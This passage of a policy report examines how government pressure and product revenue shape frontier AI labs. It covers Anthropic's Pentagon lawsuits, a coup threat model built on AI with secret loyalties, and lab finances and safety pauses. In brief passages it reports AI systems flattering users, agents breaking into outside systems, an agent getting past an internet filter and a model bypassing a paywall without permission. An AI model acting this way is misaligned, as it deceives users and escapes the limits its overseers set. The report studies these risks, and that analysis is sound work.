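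Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures in March while the case continued. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that she thought the measures were designed to punish, and wrote that if the Pentagon was worried about its chain of command, it "could just stop using Claude". Emil Michael, the Pentagon's research chief, called the ruling a disgrace and said it contained dozens of factual errors. In April, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, declined to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the courts managing how the military obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

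The final rulings split the same way. On 27 August Lin found that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). She called the government's record "slim", but her order still lets the Pentagon choose another supplier. On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the second designation by two votes to one.

The two decisions can both stand because the laws differ. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that Lin's case involved a law about the risk that an "adversary" might compromise a military system. The law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate one. The majority held that a supplier need not be hostile to be a risk. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought the second law required malicious intent too, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit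 Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

The government argued that an AI model might refuse to cooperate in the middle of an operation and that soldiers might die as a result. The majority accepted two pieces of evidence for this, according to the law firm Steptoe. Researchers at one agency had put questions to Claude that it would not answer, and Anthropic had said that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, adds that Anthropic had since fixed the refusals, and that the government had dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the military's version of Claude once installed. The Pentagon had also skipped steps the law requires before excluding a supplier, which the majority called a harmless error.

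The courts disagreed more sharply about motive. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. The majority in Washington thought the designation followed from Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not from its public advocacy. The evidence partly supports both accounts. The refusal explains why the Pentagon would stop buying Claude, but not why a contractor should be unable to use Claude for unrelated civilian work, and the president's own words suggest that politics played a part. On the other hand, a president of either party might object to a supplier that reserves the right to veto military operations. Democratic principle puts the armed forces under the control of elected officials, not a private company.

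The litigation is still open. Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October, and Krumins and Ligon (2026), in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. On 18 November the government urged the court to refuse, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects a rehearing, because the full court has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. On 20 November, Michael told CNBC that the company was "definitely" still a supply chain risk. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports his remarks and notes that the Pentagon had used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. That use casts some doubt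 on the claim that the models were too unreliable for war, though the military may simply have had no replacement ready.

This is the clearest example of a government punishing a developer that refused. Anthropic could publish its objections and claim First Amendment protection, and that claim succeeded in one court. A scientist at a state laboratory would have a much weaker claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect public employees from discipline for what they say as part of their official duties.

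### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The Commerce Department issued an order on 12 June 2026, between Lin's two rulings, that barred foreign nationals from accessing two models. Anthropic, which was then suing another part of the same government, responded by switching both off for everyone.

The government cited national security for the export control because a partner had found a way to get the capabilities of the stronger Mythos 5 out of Fable 5, the version with extra safeguards for public use. Anthropic replied that the methods were "simple" and that other publicly available models had similar weaknesses (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*). If so, the government had singled out one company for a common fault. It might still have had a good reason, since getting around the safeguards on a stronger model does more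 damage.

Partisan motive is possible but unproven. The timing is suspicious, and OpenAI received a request while Anthropic received an order. But the partner was reportedly Amazon, one of Anthropic's biggest investors, which had good reason to want Anthropic's models on sale. The request to OpenAI also suggests that the government was not only worried about a company it disliked, and it lifted the controls on Anthropic within three weeks. Anadolu Agency (2026) quotes Lutnick as saying that his department had worked with Anthropic to ensure "alignment across the US Government", which could describe a technical review or a political settlement.

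The episode shows that officials can choose who uses a frontier model without owning any part of its developer. They would have the same choice over every model a state laboratory made, and could exercise it without issuing an order, so the press might have nothing to report.

### The trade regulator and biased answers

In December 2025 Trump told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require companies to change truthful AI answers. This task was related to the "woke AI" order. On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI.

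Mondaq's *FTC Seeks Comment On AI Accuracy Policy Statement* explains the FTC's view that AI companies have marketed their products as tools that give the best answer they can, so a company deceives users if it deliberately steers a model away from the correct answer without telling them. Existing law already forbids deceiving consumers, though ordinary errors do not count as deception. The FTC's example is a company that trains a model to correct for what its developers consider "historical injustices" when it answers a factual question. A company may pursue aims other than accuracy, but it must disclose them prominently, not just in the terms of service.

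On its face, this theory is politically neutral, since it would apply equally to a company that quietly favoured the president. Undisclosed steering harms users, and requiring disclosure is milder than requiring a particular answer.

Critics objected on different grounds. *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (Noble and Tsukayama, 2026) argues that the government may not make itself the arbiter of truth. The FTC would have to decide what the correct answer was before it could prove that a model had moved away from it. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) calls the deception theory fairly aggressive and finds no serious argument that it overrides state law. Moriarty adds that the main target, a Colorado law against algorithmic discrimination, had already been repealed and replaced. The FTC nevertheless maintained that obeying such a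 state law would not be a defence against a federal deception charge.

The statement was only a proposal and created no new legal duties, so it does not show that the FTC has used its powers for partisan ends. The danger is selective enforcement, because after the Supreme Court's ruling in *Trump v. Slaughter*, a president can dismiss commissioners who pursue companies the president favors. The FTC polices businesses rather than federal agencies, so it probably could not protect users if a government laboratory slanted its own model.

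### The chatbot that contradicted the president

America.gov, a chatbot that answers questions about the federal government from official sources, went online on 29 September 2026. It is the only service in this record that the government itself ran. Cameron tested it for the New York Times in *Trump launches government chatbot that contradicts some of his claims*. It answered that Americans rather than foreign companies pay for the president's tariffs, that prosecuted voter fraud is tiny compared with the number of votes cast, and that consumer prices were not falling. It also cited the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that Trump's main domestic policy law would add trillions of dollars to the national debt.

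Within a day the chatbot began refusing to answer some political questions. When asked again whether there had been widespread fraud in the 2020 election, it replied that it did not provide political commentary. The New Republic's *Trump Reprograms Government AI Chatbot to Stop Fact-Checking His Lies* lists several such changes. On the first day the chatbot gave the budget office's figure of 10.4 million people losing health insurance by 2034, but the next day it declined to estimate how legislation would change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

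The New Republic, a magazine hostile to Trump, treats the change as deliberate, which is plausible because the refusals share a stock phrase and all cover subjects that embarrassed the president. But the two agencies that run the site, the General Services Administration and OMB, had not responded to the Times. The Straits Times' *US government’s new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (2026) mentions only speculation that the administration interfered, and reports that the chatbot continued to debunk some of Trump's other claims. The site's published policy had always excluded campaign and party information, so an innocent explanation is that its operators enforced it too broadly. A government chatbot could defensibly stay out of electoral arguments altogether, but refusing to give an official estimate about a federal health programme is harder to defend, because the site exists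 to answer questions about federal programmes.

People noticed the change in the chatbot's behaviour because the site was open to everyone and reporters had saved its first answers, but they could not see the cause. There would have been much less to report if the chatbot had launched with the refusals already in place. As far as these accounts go, the makers never had it state falsehoods about the election. It stopped answering, which is a mild form of partisan use if it was partisan at all.

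OMB, which is part of the Executive Office of the President, helps run the chatbot and wrote the rules on neutral AI for other agencies. A public laboratory would need more separation than this between the people who run a model and the people who benefit from its answers.

### When AI replaces the people who could refuse

The extreme case of partisan use is a coup. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that AI more capable than people could let a very small group, perhaps one person, seize power even in an established democracy. Coups have always needed soldiers to obey and officials to keep the state running, and they can fail if enough of these people refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar identify three ways advanced AI could remove that obstacle.

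Singular loyalty means AI systems openly answer to one person and replace staff who had other loyalties. Secret loyalty means the systems appear to serve an institution and pass its tests, but secretly serve someone else at critical moments. Exclusive access means a few people have capabilities in strategy, hacking, persuasion or weapons design that nobody else can match. Each takes a different form for a head of state than for the head of an AI company.

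| | Head of state | Chief of an AI company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Singular loyalty | Replaces soldiers and officials with AI that follows orders a person might refuse | Replaces the engineers and security staff who could expose or stop a plot |
| Secret loyalty | Needs the help of people who build the models | Has it built into models that the army and other agencies buy |
| Exclusive access | Keeps the best model within a small political circle | Uses a new model internally before outsiders know it exists |

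A head of state already has an army and the legal right to command it, so singular loyalty is the most direct route. A government could openly replace officers with obedient machines as a modernisation programme, and might sincerely mean it as one until a crisis came. A company chief has no army and would have to capture one, so secret loyalty is the more natural method. Once AI systems do much of the work of building their successors, a hidden loyalty could also pass from one generation of models to the next with few people involved.

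A president who wants AI models with a secret loyalty to the president must today recruit conspirators in a company that has its own lawyers, shareholders and reputation. If the models were instead built in a state laboratory whose director the president could dismiss, the same person could command the army, appoint the people who train the models and decide who may use the strongest one. Davidson et al. also see risks in companies, because a chief executive faces no election and a government might not understand the models it buys.

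The argument concerns AI that can replace the people who run the state's most important work, and no country has given AI that much control. Its weakest step is probably the assumption that armies and ministries would hand over control without insisting on safeguards. Militaries are slow to trust new systems with force, and they have reason to fear a weapon that someone else controls. But the argument does not require bad faith at the start, and competition with another country could make armies less cautious.

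"AI-Enabled Coups" recommends that developers adopt rules against helping with coups and write them into model specifications, terms of service and government contracts. It also recommends independent checks for hidden loyalties, and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several suppliers. These remedies bear on the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, because a model that can refuse an order is both a safeguard against a coup and, for the Pentagon, a supply chain risk. The difficult question is who decides what the model refuses. A democratic legislature could decide, but neither the Pentagon's phrase "all lawful purposes" nor Anthropic's two exceptions came from one.

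### One project or several

Some people would go further than a public laboratory and merge all Western work on AGI into one government-led project. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), Hadshar and Davidson found it very unclear whether merging would be good or bad, and tentatively guessed that it would be bad overall.

Merging would end the race between Western companies. A single project with a comfortable lead could slow down when its models looked dangerous, which is the best argument for merging if the mission is safety. But a single national project might alarm China into moving faster. It is also unclear whether the West's lead would grow, because pooling computing power and researchers could speed the project up, while bureaucracy and the lack of competition could slow it down.

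They were also uncertain whether a single project would be more secure. It would have fewer places to attack and could use the government's best defences, but it would also be a more valuable target, so hostile states would try harder to steal from it.

They were most confident about the effect on power, and it decided their guess. A single project would have no domestic rival to check it, and people outside it would have nothing comparable to use. If its leaders abused it, nobody else would have the means to notice or resist. Several projects can at least expose one another's conduct, and if a government mistreats one, the others can embarrass it.

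Their guess depends on how likely a coup is compared with an accident caused by a race, and they had no way to measure either. Somebody who thinks racing is the main danger could accept every step of their argument and still prefer a single project. How that project is governed also matters. They thought it more useful to make either arrangement work well than to campaign for one. Their view conflicts somewhat with Forethought's case for a government-led project, but the two are compatible if several governments share control or if the public project competes with private ones.

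### Private owners slant models too

Politics can also influence privately controlled AI. In February 2025, when users asked Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, who spread the most misinformation, its displayed reasoning showed an instruction to ignore sources claiming that Musk or Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, one of xAI's founders, confirmed the instruction and said an employee had added it without asking. The company removed it.

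Whoever ordered it, the instruction did to a private chatbot roughly what critics accuse the government of doing to America.gov. Users noticed in much the same way, by asking an awkward question and examining the reply. The instruction protected Trump as well as Musk, the chatbot's owner, who was then working for Trump in the White House. An owner who wants a government's favour, or shares its politics, may slant a model without any official asking. The law can treat such an owner as a speaker with rights of his own, so a court would be less likely to stop him than to stop an agency.

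A government that owns a model has powers a private owner lacks. Musk could edit Grok, but he could not make anyone use it, and OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offered rival models. A government can slant its own model and also put pressure on other developers, as the US government did with contracts and export controls in 2026. If a government owned the only frontier laboratory, users would have no comparable model to check the government's model against.

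Publishing a chatbot's system prompt helps expose partisan edits, whether its owner is public or private. After an unauthorised edit in May 2025 led Grok to raise claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI began publishing the chatbot's system prompts. Anyone can now check them for such edits, although they would not show a slant introduced during training.

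## Product revenue pressure in private labs

Private labs have to sell products, satisfy investors and pay for computing. Product revenue pressure is the effect of those needs on what the labs build and release, and it has little to do with parties or elections. It distorts a lab's safety mission if it leads the lab to release a model it would otherwise have held back under that mission, or to start training one before its safeguards are ready.

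The best evidence comes from Anthropic, which had to disclose its finances to go public. On 26 October 2026 it published its prospectus, the document American companies must file before selling shares to the public, and its shares began trading on 19 November. OpenAI plans to delay its listing until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*, so outsiders know its finances mainly from press reports.

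### The price of a week's delay

A lab pays for a model before it earns anything from it, and then needs new revenue to train the next model and to pay bills it has already agreed to. Those upcoming expenses give it a reason to release a model early, while the money already spent does not, because releasing early doesn't bring it back.

Most of the revenue comes from new models. More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (2026) puts that quarter's revenue at $16.8 billion, so the newer models brought in at least $13 billion, or about $1 billion a week. Competitors catch up quickly, and no leading lab has kept the best model for long. The price of processing text with AI has also dropped 97% since the end of 2024, by Morningstar's figures.

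A week's delay can cost a lab a week of sales that it never recovers. Suppose a rival's better model will come out in June whatever happens. A lab that releases its own model in March has three months to sell the best product on the market, but only two if safety tests delay the release until April.

Computing contracts add to the pressure for revenue. *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised at least $114.5 billion to Google, at least $110 billion to Amazon and at least $44.9 billion to Microsoft, and must pay most of this whether or not it uses the computing. Anthropic has also agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion with a SpaceX subsidiary, though either side can cancel with 90 days' notice from early 2027. Published totals differ, mainly because some include contracts that Anthropic could still cancel.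 Yeni Şafak gives at least $417 billion, Tully's *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (2026) gives $441 billion, and a New York Times tally gives $807 billion. The lowest total equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 pace, or about six years at its third-quarter pace.

Anthropic's revenue is much less certain than its costs. Around 80% of its revenue in the first half of 2026 came from customers who pay according to use, and many can cut back whenever they like. Five customers supplied about a quarter of revenue in the first nine months of the year (Muppidi and Hirsch, 2026, *Seven numbers that explain Anthropic's business after IPO announcement*). Anthropic acknowledged that slower growth could leave it short of cash and more likely to default on its financing agreements (NDTV Profit, *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*). Understanding AI estimates that annual revenue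 must reach hundreds of billions of dollars for the spending to pay off.

Investors also expect growth. Anthropic's revenue grew by 145% in the second quarter of 2026 and by 45% in the third. In October, after the company disclosed some of its finances, some investors cut their valuation of it from about $2 trillion to $1.5 trillion within a week, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing shows explosive growth, risks and staggering costs* (2026). Technology shares were also falling at the time, so slower growth was probably only part of the reason.

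These figures allow a rough estimate of what a six-week delay might cost. At 45% a quarter, revenue grows by about 19% in six weeks. If all the growth came from new models, and every later model also slipped by six weeks, Anthropic's revenue would stay about 16% below where it would otherwise have been, or $2.6 billion a quarter at the third quarter's level. The true cost is probably lower, because some growth comes from new customers for existing models.

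Safety staff who want a delay have to argue against a revenue figure, and the benefits of delay are harder to quantify. Suppose a delay would cost a lab $3 billion and lower the chance of a $500 billion accident by one percentage point. The delay would be worth $5 billion to the public. But if such an accident would cost the lab only $100 billion in lawsuits and lost customers, the delay would be worth $1 billion to the lab, which would go ahead if it considered only its own finances. An opinion piece in Common Dreams traces this gap to limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The rule relies on insurance or regulation to cover the harm to everyone else, which isn't possible with a catastrophe.

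Anthropic could nevertheless survive a six-week delay. It had about $132 billion in cash and readily accessible investments at the end of June, and it earned more than $1 billion in interest in six months. Zvi Mowshowitz calculates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), a close reading of the prospectus, that the company's cash flow for the first half of the year was positive $3.9 billion. The pressure on Anthropic is to keep growing fast enough to justify its valuation and its contracts.

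### What Anthropic told investors about safety

Anthropic told investors that its safety measures could slow its progress relative to competitors without similar constraints, and that pausing training could delay revenue. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, it also acknowledged that new models might arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. In the draft prospectus, it reportedly described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of launches as part of staying at the frontier.

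These warnings show that the company recognises the pressure, but not that the pressure changed any decision. Jay Ritter, who studies stock market listings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks. A company has little reason to omit a risk, because investors who were warned will find it harder to sue.

Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, or roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion out of about $33 billion, came from customers it later found to be breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. Some of them may have broken only commercial terms, which need not involve any danger. But the company keeps earning money from these customers while it investigates them, so it earns more when investigations take longer. It expects the share to fall as enforcement improves, but doesn't know how much this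 will slow its growth.

Releasing a model too early can also be expensive. Anthropic told investors that it might discover dangerous abilities only after release and have to withdraw or retrain a model "at significant expense" (quoted in The New Republic's *Anthropic’s Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects*, 2026). This risk gives a purely commercial lab some reason to test carefully, especially for faults that customers would notice.

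### Decisions that followed the money

OpenAI's founders announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". In 2019 OpenAI decided it needed billions of dollars and created a commercial subsidiary that capped the first investors' returns at 100 times their money. The non-profit kept control of the subsidiary. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed ending that control. A few months later the Japanese investor SoftBank agreed to lead a funding round of up to $40 billion, with the right to invest far less if OpenAI did not restructure by the end of 2025.

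OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. After talks with them, it said in May 2025 that the non-profit would stay in control. The new structure took effect that October, with the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, holding about 26% of the company and Microsoft about 27%. It removed the caps on investors' returns but kept the non-profit in control. This is strong evidence that the need for capital changed OpenAI's structure, and some evidence that public officials can limit the change.

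On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and the chatbot began flattering its users. It praised absurd business plans and encouraged some people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI started withdrawing the update three days later. The company said in May that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Some expert testers had felt before the launch that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because its standard evaluations looked good and users in a trial liked the new version. It later called this the wrong decision.

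A company that sells subscriptions has good reason to pursue users' approval, even though approval is not revenue. The episode shows a commercial measure outweighing the doubts of testers whose job was to notice problems. It is weaker evidence that OpenAI made this trade-off knowingly, since the company had no test for flattery at the time and the testers had only a vague feeling to report. OpenAI also corrected the mistake within days, after public ridicule, and promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to block future launches.

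Anthropic's change to its pause pledge in February 2026 is harder to interpret. Since 2023, it had promised to pause training more powerful models if its safeguards fell behind what the models could do. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company dropped that promise and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. It replaced the promise with published safety roadmaps and risk reports. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, told TIME that it would help nobody if Anthropic stopped while competitors carried on.

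A lab with no investors could sincerely make this safety argument. But the revision removed the promise for the situation where keeping it would hurt Anthropic most, when a rival was close behind. Like governments that promise not to build flood defences, Anthropic found a reason to abandon a commitment as the time to honour it approached. Revenue may have played only a small part, but the commercial race makes pausing alone so damaging.

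### Decisions to hold back

Private labs also gave up some revenue in 2026. The table lists the main decisions that the two companies disclosed or the press reported.

| Decision | What the company stopped | What came before | Known cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, August | One kind of training for two weeks, and its largest planned run until 28 August | Its agents broke into Hugging Face in July | No public figure |
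| Anthropic, August | Some outside cybersecurity tests and higher-risk training | Its models got into real organisations' systems | No public figure |
| OpenAI, late September | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | An agent got past an internet filter, and agents had probed US government sites | No public figure |
| OpenAI, late September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests | A product launch, value unknown |
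| Anthropic, 30 November | The first stage of training its next model, for at least six weeks | No specific incident, according to Amodei | "Costly delays", no figure |

No American law required any of these decisions. But the first three followed incidents, so they are more like a factory stopping a machine after an accident than a company accepting a loss out of caution. The August pause also seems to have done OpenAI little commercial harm, since the company began selling GPT-6 Astra, its most capable model, on 3 September, about two weeks after announcing the pause.

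Shelving GPT-6.1 Astra was a more impressive decision. OpenAI had a finished product and a planned date, but it held the model back because of its own tests, as a safety mission calls for, though the model had not hurt anyone. But senators and the Federal Trade Commission were already investigating the company, and another escape might have led to new laws and lost customers. OpenAI also kept selling GPT-6 Astra, so it gave up an improvement rather than its main source of income.

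Anthropic's delay is the most plausibly voluntary. Amodei wrote that neither an incident nor a credible concern about one had prompted it. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that he meant the delay to hold the company to a "higher standard of safety". *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* (Mathur) adds that more than 100 extra employees, some of them senior technical leaders, are moving to safety projects, and that the company has fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Amodei called six weeks substantial in an industry where the leading American labs are often only a few months apart. According to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026), he may extend the delay "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

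Anthropic also introduced a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Mowshowitz reads the company's prospectus to mean that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can help build their successors, so the wait restricts a use of its models that it values highly.

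Anthropic's commercial interests partly align with its safety mission in this case. Better protection against theft keeps dangerous models away from criminals and foreign governments, but it also protects Anthropic's most valuable asset. A company short of computing power can use the chips it isn't training on to serve customers. Amodei is also campaigning for laws that would require testing at every lab, and his case is more convincing if his own company has slowed down first. The delay may still have been sincere, but these benefits make it weaker evidence that safety can prevail over revenue when the two conflict.

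Public alarm may also have mattered. In October the Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about the safety of its products, and the company admitted that Claude had bypassed a paywall without permission. Voters then elected a Congress more hostile to the AI industry. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay may well be true, but caution was also politically advantageous when the decision was made.

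Investors may have known about the delay too. NDTV's *Anthropic Halts AI Training Over Security Concerns Ahead Of IPO* reports that the October prospectus mentioned a delay of more than a month in training a new frontier model, to guard against theft. This could easily be the same delay, since the stated reason and the length both fit. If so, people who bought the shares in November could have read about it beforehand, and Anthropic accepted the risk of scaring them off.

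### Who inside a lab can say no

Both companies have created bodies meant to protect their missions from investors. Anthropic and the OpenAI company that the foundation controls are both Delaware public benefit corporations. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the duty of such a corporation as balancing shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public benefit. Anthropic's stated benefit is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity.

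Directors have a lot of freedom in balancing shareholders' interests against the company's public purpose. They can release a model or hold it back at shareholders' expense, and a court will normally accept either decision if they are informed and have no conflict of interest. Only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over the balance. In a listed company, the threshold is 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. A bystander harmed by a model can sue for damages but can't enforce the company's public purpose.

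Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company. The trust can generally elect and remove a majority of the directors, so it could replace directors who released a model recklessly, but it cannot block a release directly. The trust's shares carry no other votes and no right to profits. On most other shareholder matters, including the election of the remaining directors, a single share held by the seven co-founders carries 50.1% of the votes.

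This arrangement makes it nearly impossible for outside investors to force the founders to release a model, but it protects the mission less well from the founders themselves. Mowshowitz concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust, and that the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety. The trust's appointment of Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings to the board in 2025 fits that description, since he is known for running a business. If the founders care more about safety than the trustees do, their power to overrule the trust could protect the mission, but it makes the safeguard depend on seven people who all own large numbers of shares.

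Limiting investors' votes also leaves other sources of pressure in place. Amazon and Google are among Anthropic's largest shareholders and sell it computing, as Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026) notes, and they also resell its models. They don't need to win a vote to influence a company that owes them more than $200 billion in future payments. Investors who cannot vote out a chief executive can still sell their shares, which makes it more expensive to raise money and harder to keep staff who are paid in stock.

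OpenAI's safeguard has stronger legal powers than Anthropic's. The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them. Under the conditions agreed with the attorneys general in 2025, the foundation's safety and security committee can halt a release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns. This rule is much clearer than the duty of Anthropic's directors to balance the two.

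Shared directors and a financial stake weaken the foundation's oversight of OpenAI. Most of the foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when the restructuring took effect, although Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, did not. The foundation's charitable budget comes mostly from its stake in the company, worth about $130 billion at the time, so it has less to give away if delaying a release lowers OpenAI's value.

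Neither the trust nor the committee is publicly known to have overruled a commercial decision. Amodei announced Anthropic's delay himself, and the reports on GPT-6.1 Astra describe internal tests rather than an order from the committee. The safeguards may be working out of public view, with executives holding back because they know they could be overruled, or the safeguards may never have been strong enough to matter.

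The one public test of a non-profit board's control over a private frontier lab came in November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The dispute was not about one product. Within days, more than 700 of roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Microsoft offered to hire them. The board reinstated Altman after five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left. They had the legal power to dismiss him, but they couldn't run a lab whose staff and main investor were ready to go elsewhere.

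### Whether customers reward safety

Product revenue would be a much smaller problem if customers paid for safety. Amodei argued in September 2026 that companies can pursue commercial success while competing on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). Anthropic's results offer some support, since the lab advertises its caution most heavily and increased its revenue nearly 14-fold in a year. Investors did not punish the delay either. Around the time Anthropic announced it, the company's shares were up 8% at $99, against an offer price of $83, as HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* (2026) reports from the Financial Times.

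Both facts have other explanations. Customers may have chosen Claude because it writes good code, and one day's share price reflects many things, particularly if investors already knew about the delay. Developers are also switching to cheaper alternatives. Openly published models, which anyone can run without the original developer's monitoring, handled 13% of the text traffic on the developer platform Vercel in April and more than half in August. Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the money spent there, so many customers will pay for quality, but this doesn't show that they will pay for safety.

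Business customers probably reward some kinds of safety. A bank wants a model that keeps its data private, follows instructions and doesn't break into other companies' systems. But a safety mission is largely about preventing harm to people who aren't customers. The bank has much less reason to pay extra for a model that refuses to help strangers design a weapon, because that refusal mostly protects those people.

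Consumers are a less reliable source of pressure for safety. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because so many people had complained. OpenAI had already reversed the April update that made GPT-4o more flattering, but many of those who complained missed the model because it was warmer and more agreeable than GPT-5.

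## What other industries show about public and private owners

Governments and private owners have not yet run comparable frontier laboratories, but other hazardous industries have a longer record. The evidence on state banks before elections concerned loans, whereas mistakes at power stations, hospitals and water systems can injure people. Governments and companies both run such sites, and researchers have counted the failures at thousands of them. Accident inquiries show in more detail how pressure reaches engineers, but they cover only organisations where something went badly wrong, so they cannot show how often such failures happen.

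### Nuclear plants after a sale

In the late 1990s, American states began opening electricity generation to competition. Over the next few years, utilities transferred about half of the country's nuclear reactors to companies that sold power at market prices. The economist Catherine Hausman (2014), in *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, found that safety improved after the transfers, although some policymakers had feared that the new owners would cut corners to make money.

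The sellers were "public utilities", an American term for companies that serve the public, and investors owned nearly all of them. The main exception was the New York Power Authority, a state body that sold two reactors in 2000. Before the sales, state commissions set the utilities' prices to cover their costs plus a fair return, which gave them little reason to run a plant efficiently. Hausman was therefore mainly comparing weak and strong commercial incentives under private ownership. Her results are evidence on whether revenue pressure damages safety, but they are little evidence on whether governments run reactors better or worse than companies. A few of the reactors that were not sold belonged to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal corporation, but her main estimates do not separate them from the rest.

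An earlier version of the study, in Hausman's doctoral thesis *Essays in Energy and Environmental Economics* (2013), covers 103 reactors. Because the sales happened at different times and half the reactors were never for sale, Hausman could compare the change at each sold reactor with the change over the same years at reactors that kept their owners. This removes the effects of nationwide trends and permanent differences between plants. Her data came from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses and inspects reactors.

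| Measure | Average per reactor per year | Change after a sale | Change after a sale, for a given output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unplanned shutdowns and power changes | 0.86 | 17% fewer | 28% fewer |
| Fires | 0.07 | 46% fewer | 54% fewer |
| Serious enforcement actions by the NRC | 0.44 | 35% fewer | 42% fewer |

The last column matters because the sold reactors also ran more of the time, which gave more opportunities for something to go wrong. Workers' radiation exposure also fell, but that estimate is very imprecise.

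The other estimates are also uncertain, and none is statistically significant at the 5% level before the adjustment for output. The data rule out an increase of more than about 6% in unplanned shutdowns or enforcement actions. But fires are so rare, with one reported fire per reactor every 14 years on average, that the data are compatible with an increase of about a quarter. Enforcement actions had been rising at the reactors before their sale, so some of the later fall may have been a return to normal.

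Hausman's explanation is that a nuclear plant costs a lot to build but little to run, so its owner loses money whenever a fault shuts it down. A regulated utility could often charge its customers for the replacement electricity, but a company selling at market prices could not. The maintenance that prevents shutdowns also tends to prevent accidents. One buyer, Entergy, flew a specialist and his equipment from one reactor to another on the company jet to fix a generator.

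This explanation depends on conditions that may not hold elsewhere. In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hausman stressed that it relies on a strong regulator that can close an unsafe plant. She also could not measure the risk of a catastrophe, only smaller events that probably become more common as that risk rises. In 2010 the law limited the industry's total liability for one accident to roughly $12 billion, so owners would not bear the full cost of a meltdown. An owner about to close a plant might also skip repairs because it has few future profits to protect.

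The financial incentive for safety is also weaker for a frontier lab than for a reactor's owner. The owner protects revenue by keeping an existing plant in good condition. A lab has a similar reason to keep its current models reliable, but many of its safety decisions are about whether to start selling a new model, and caution in those decisions delays revenue.

### Public and private polluters

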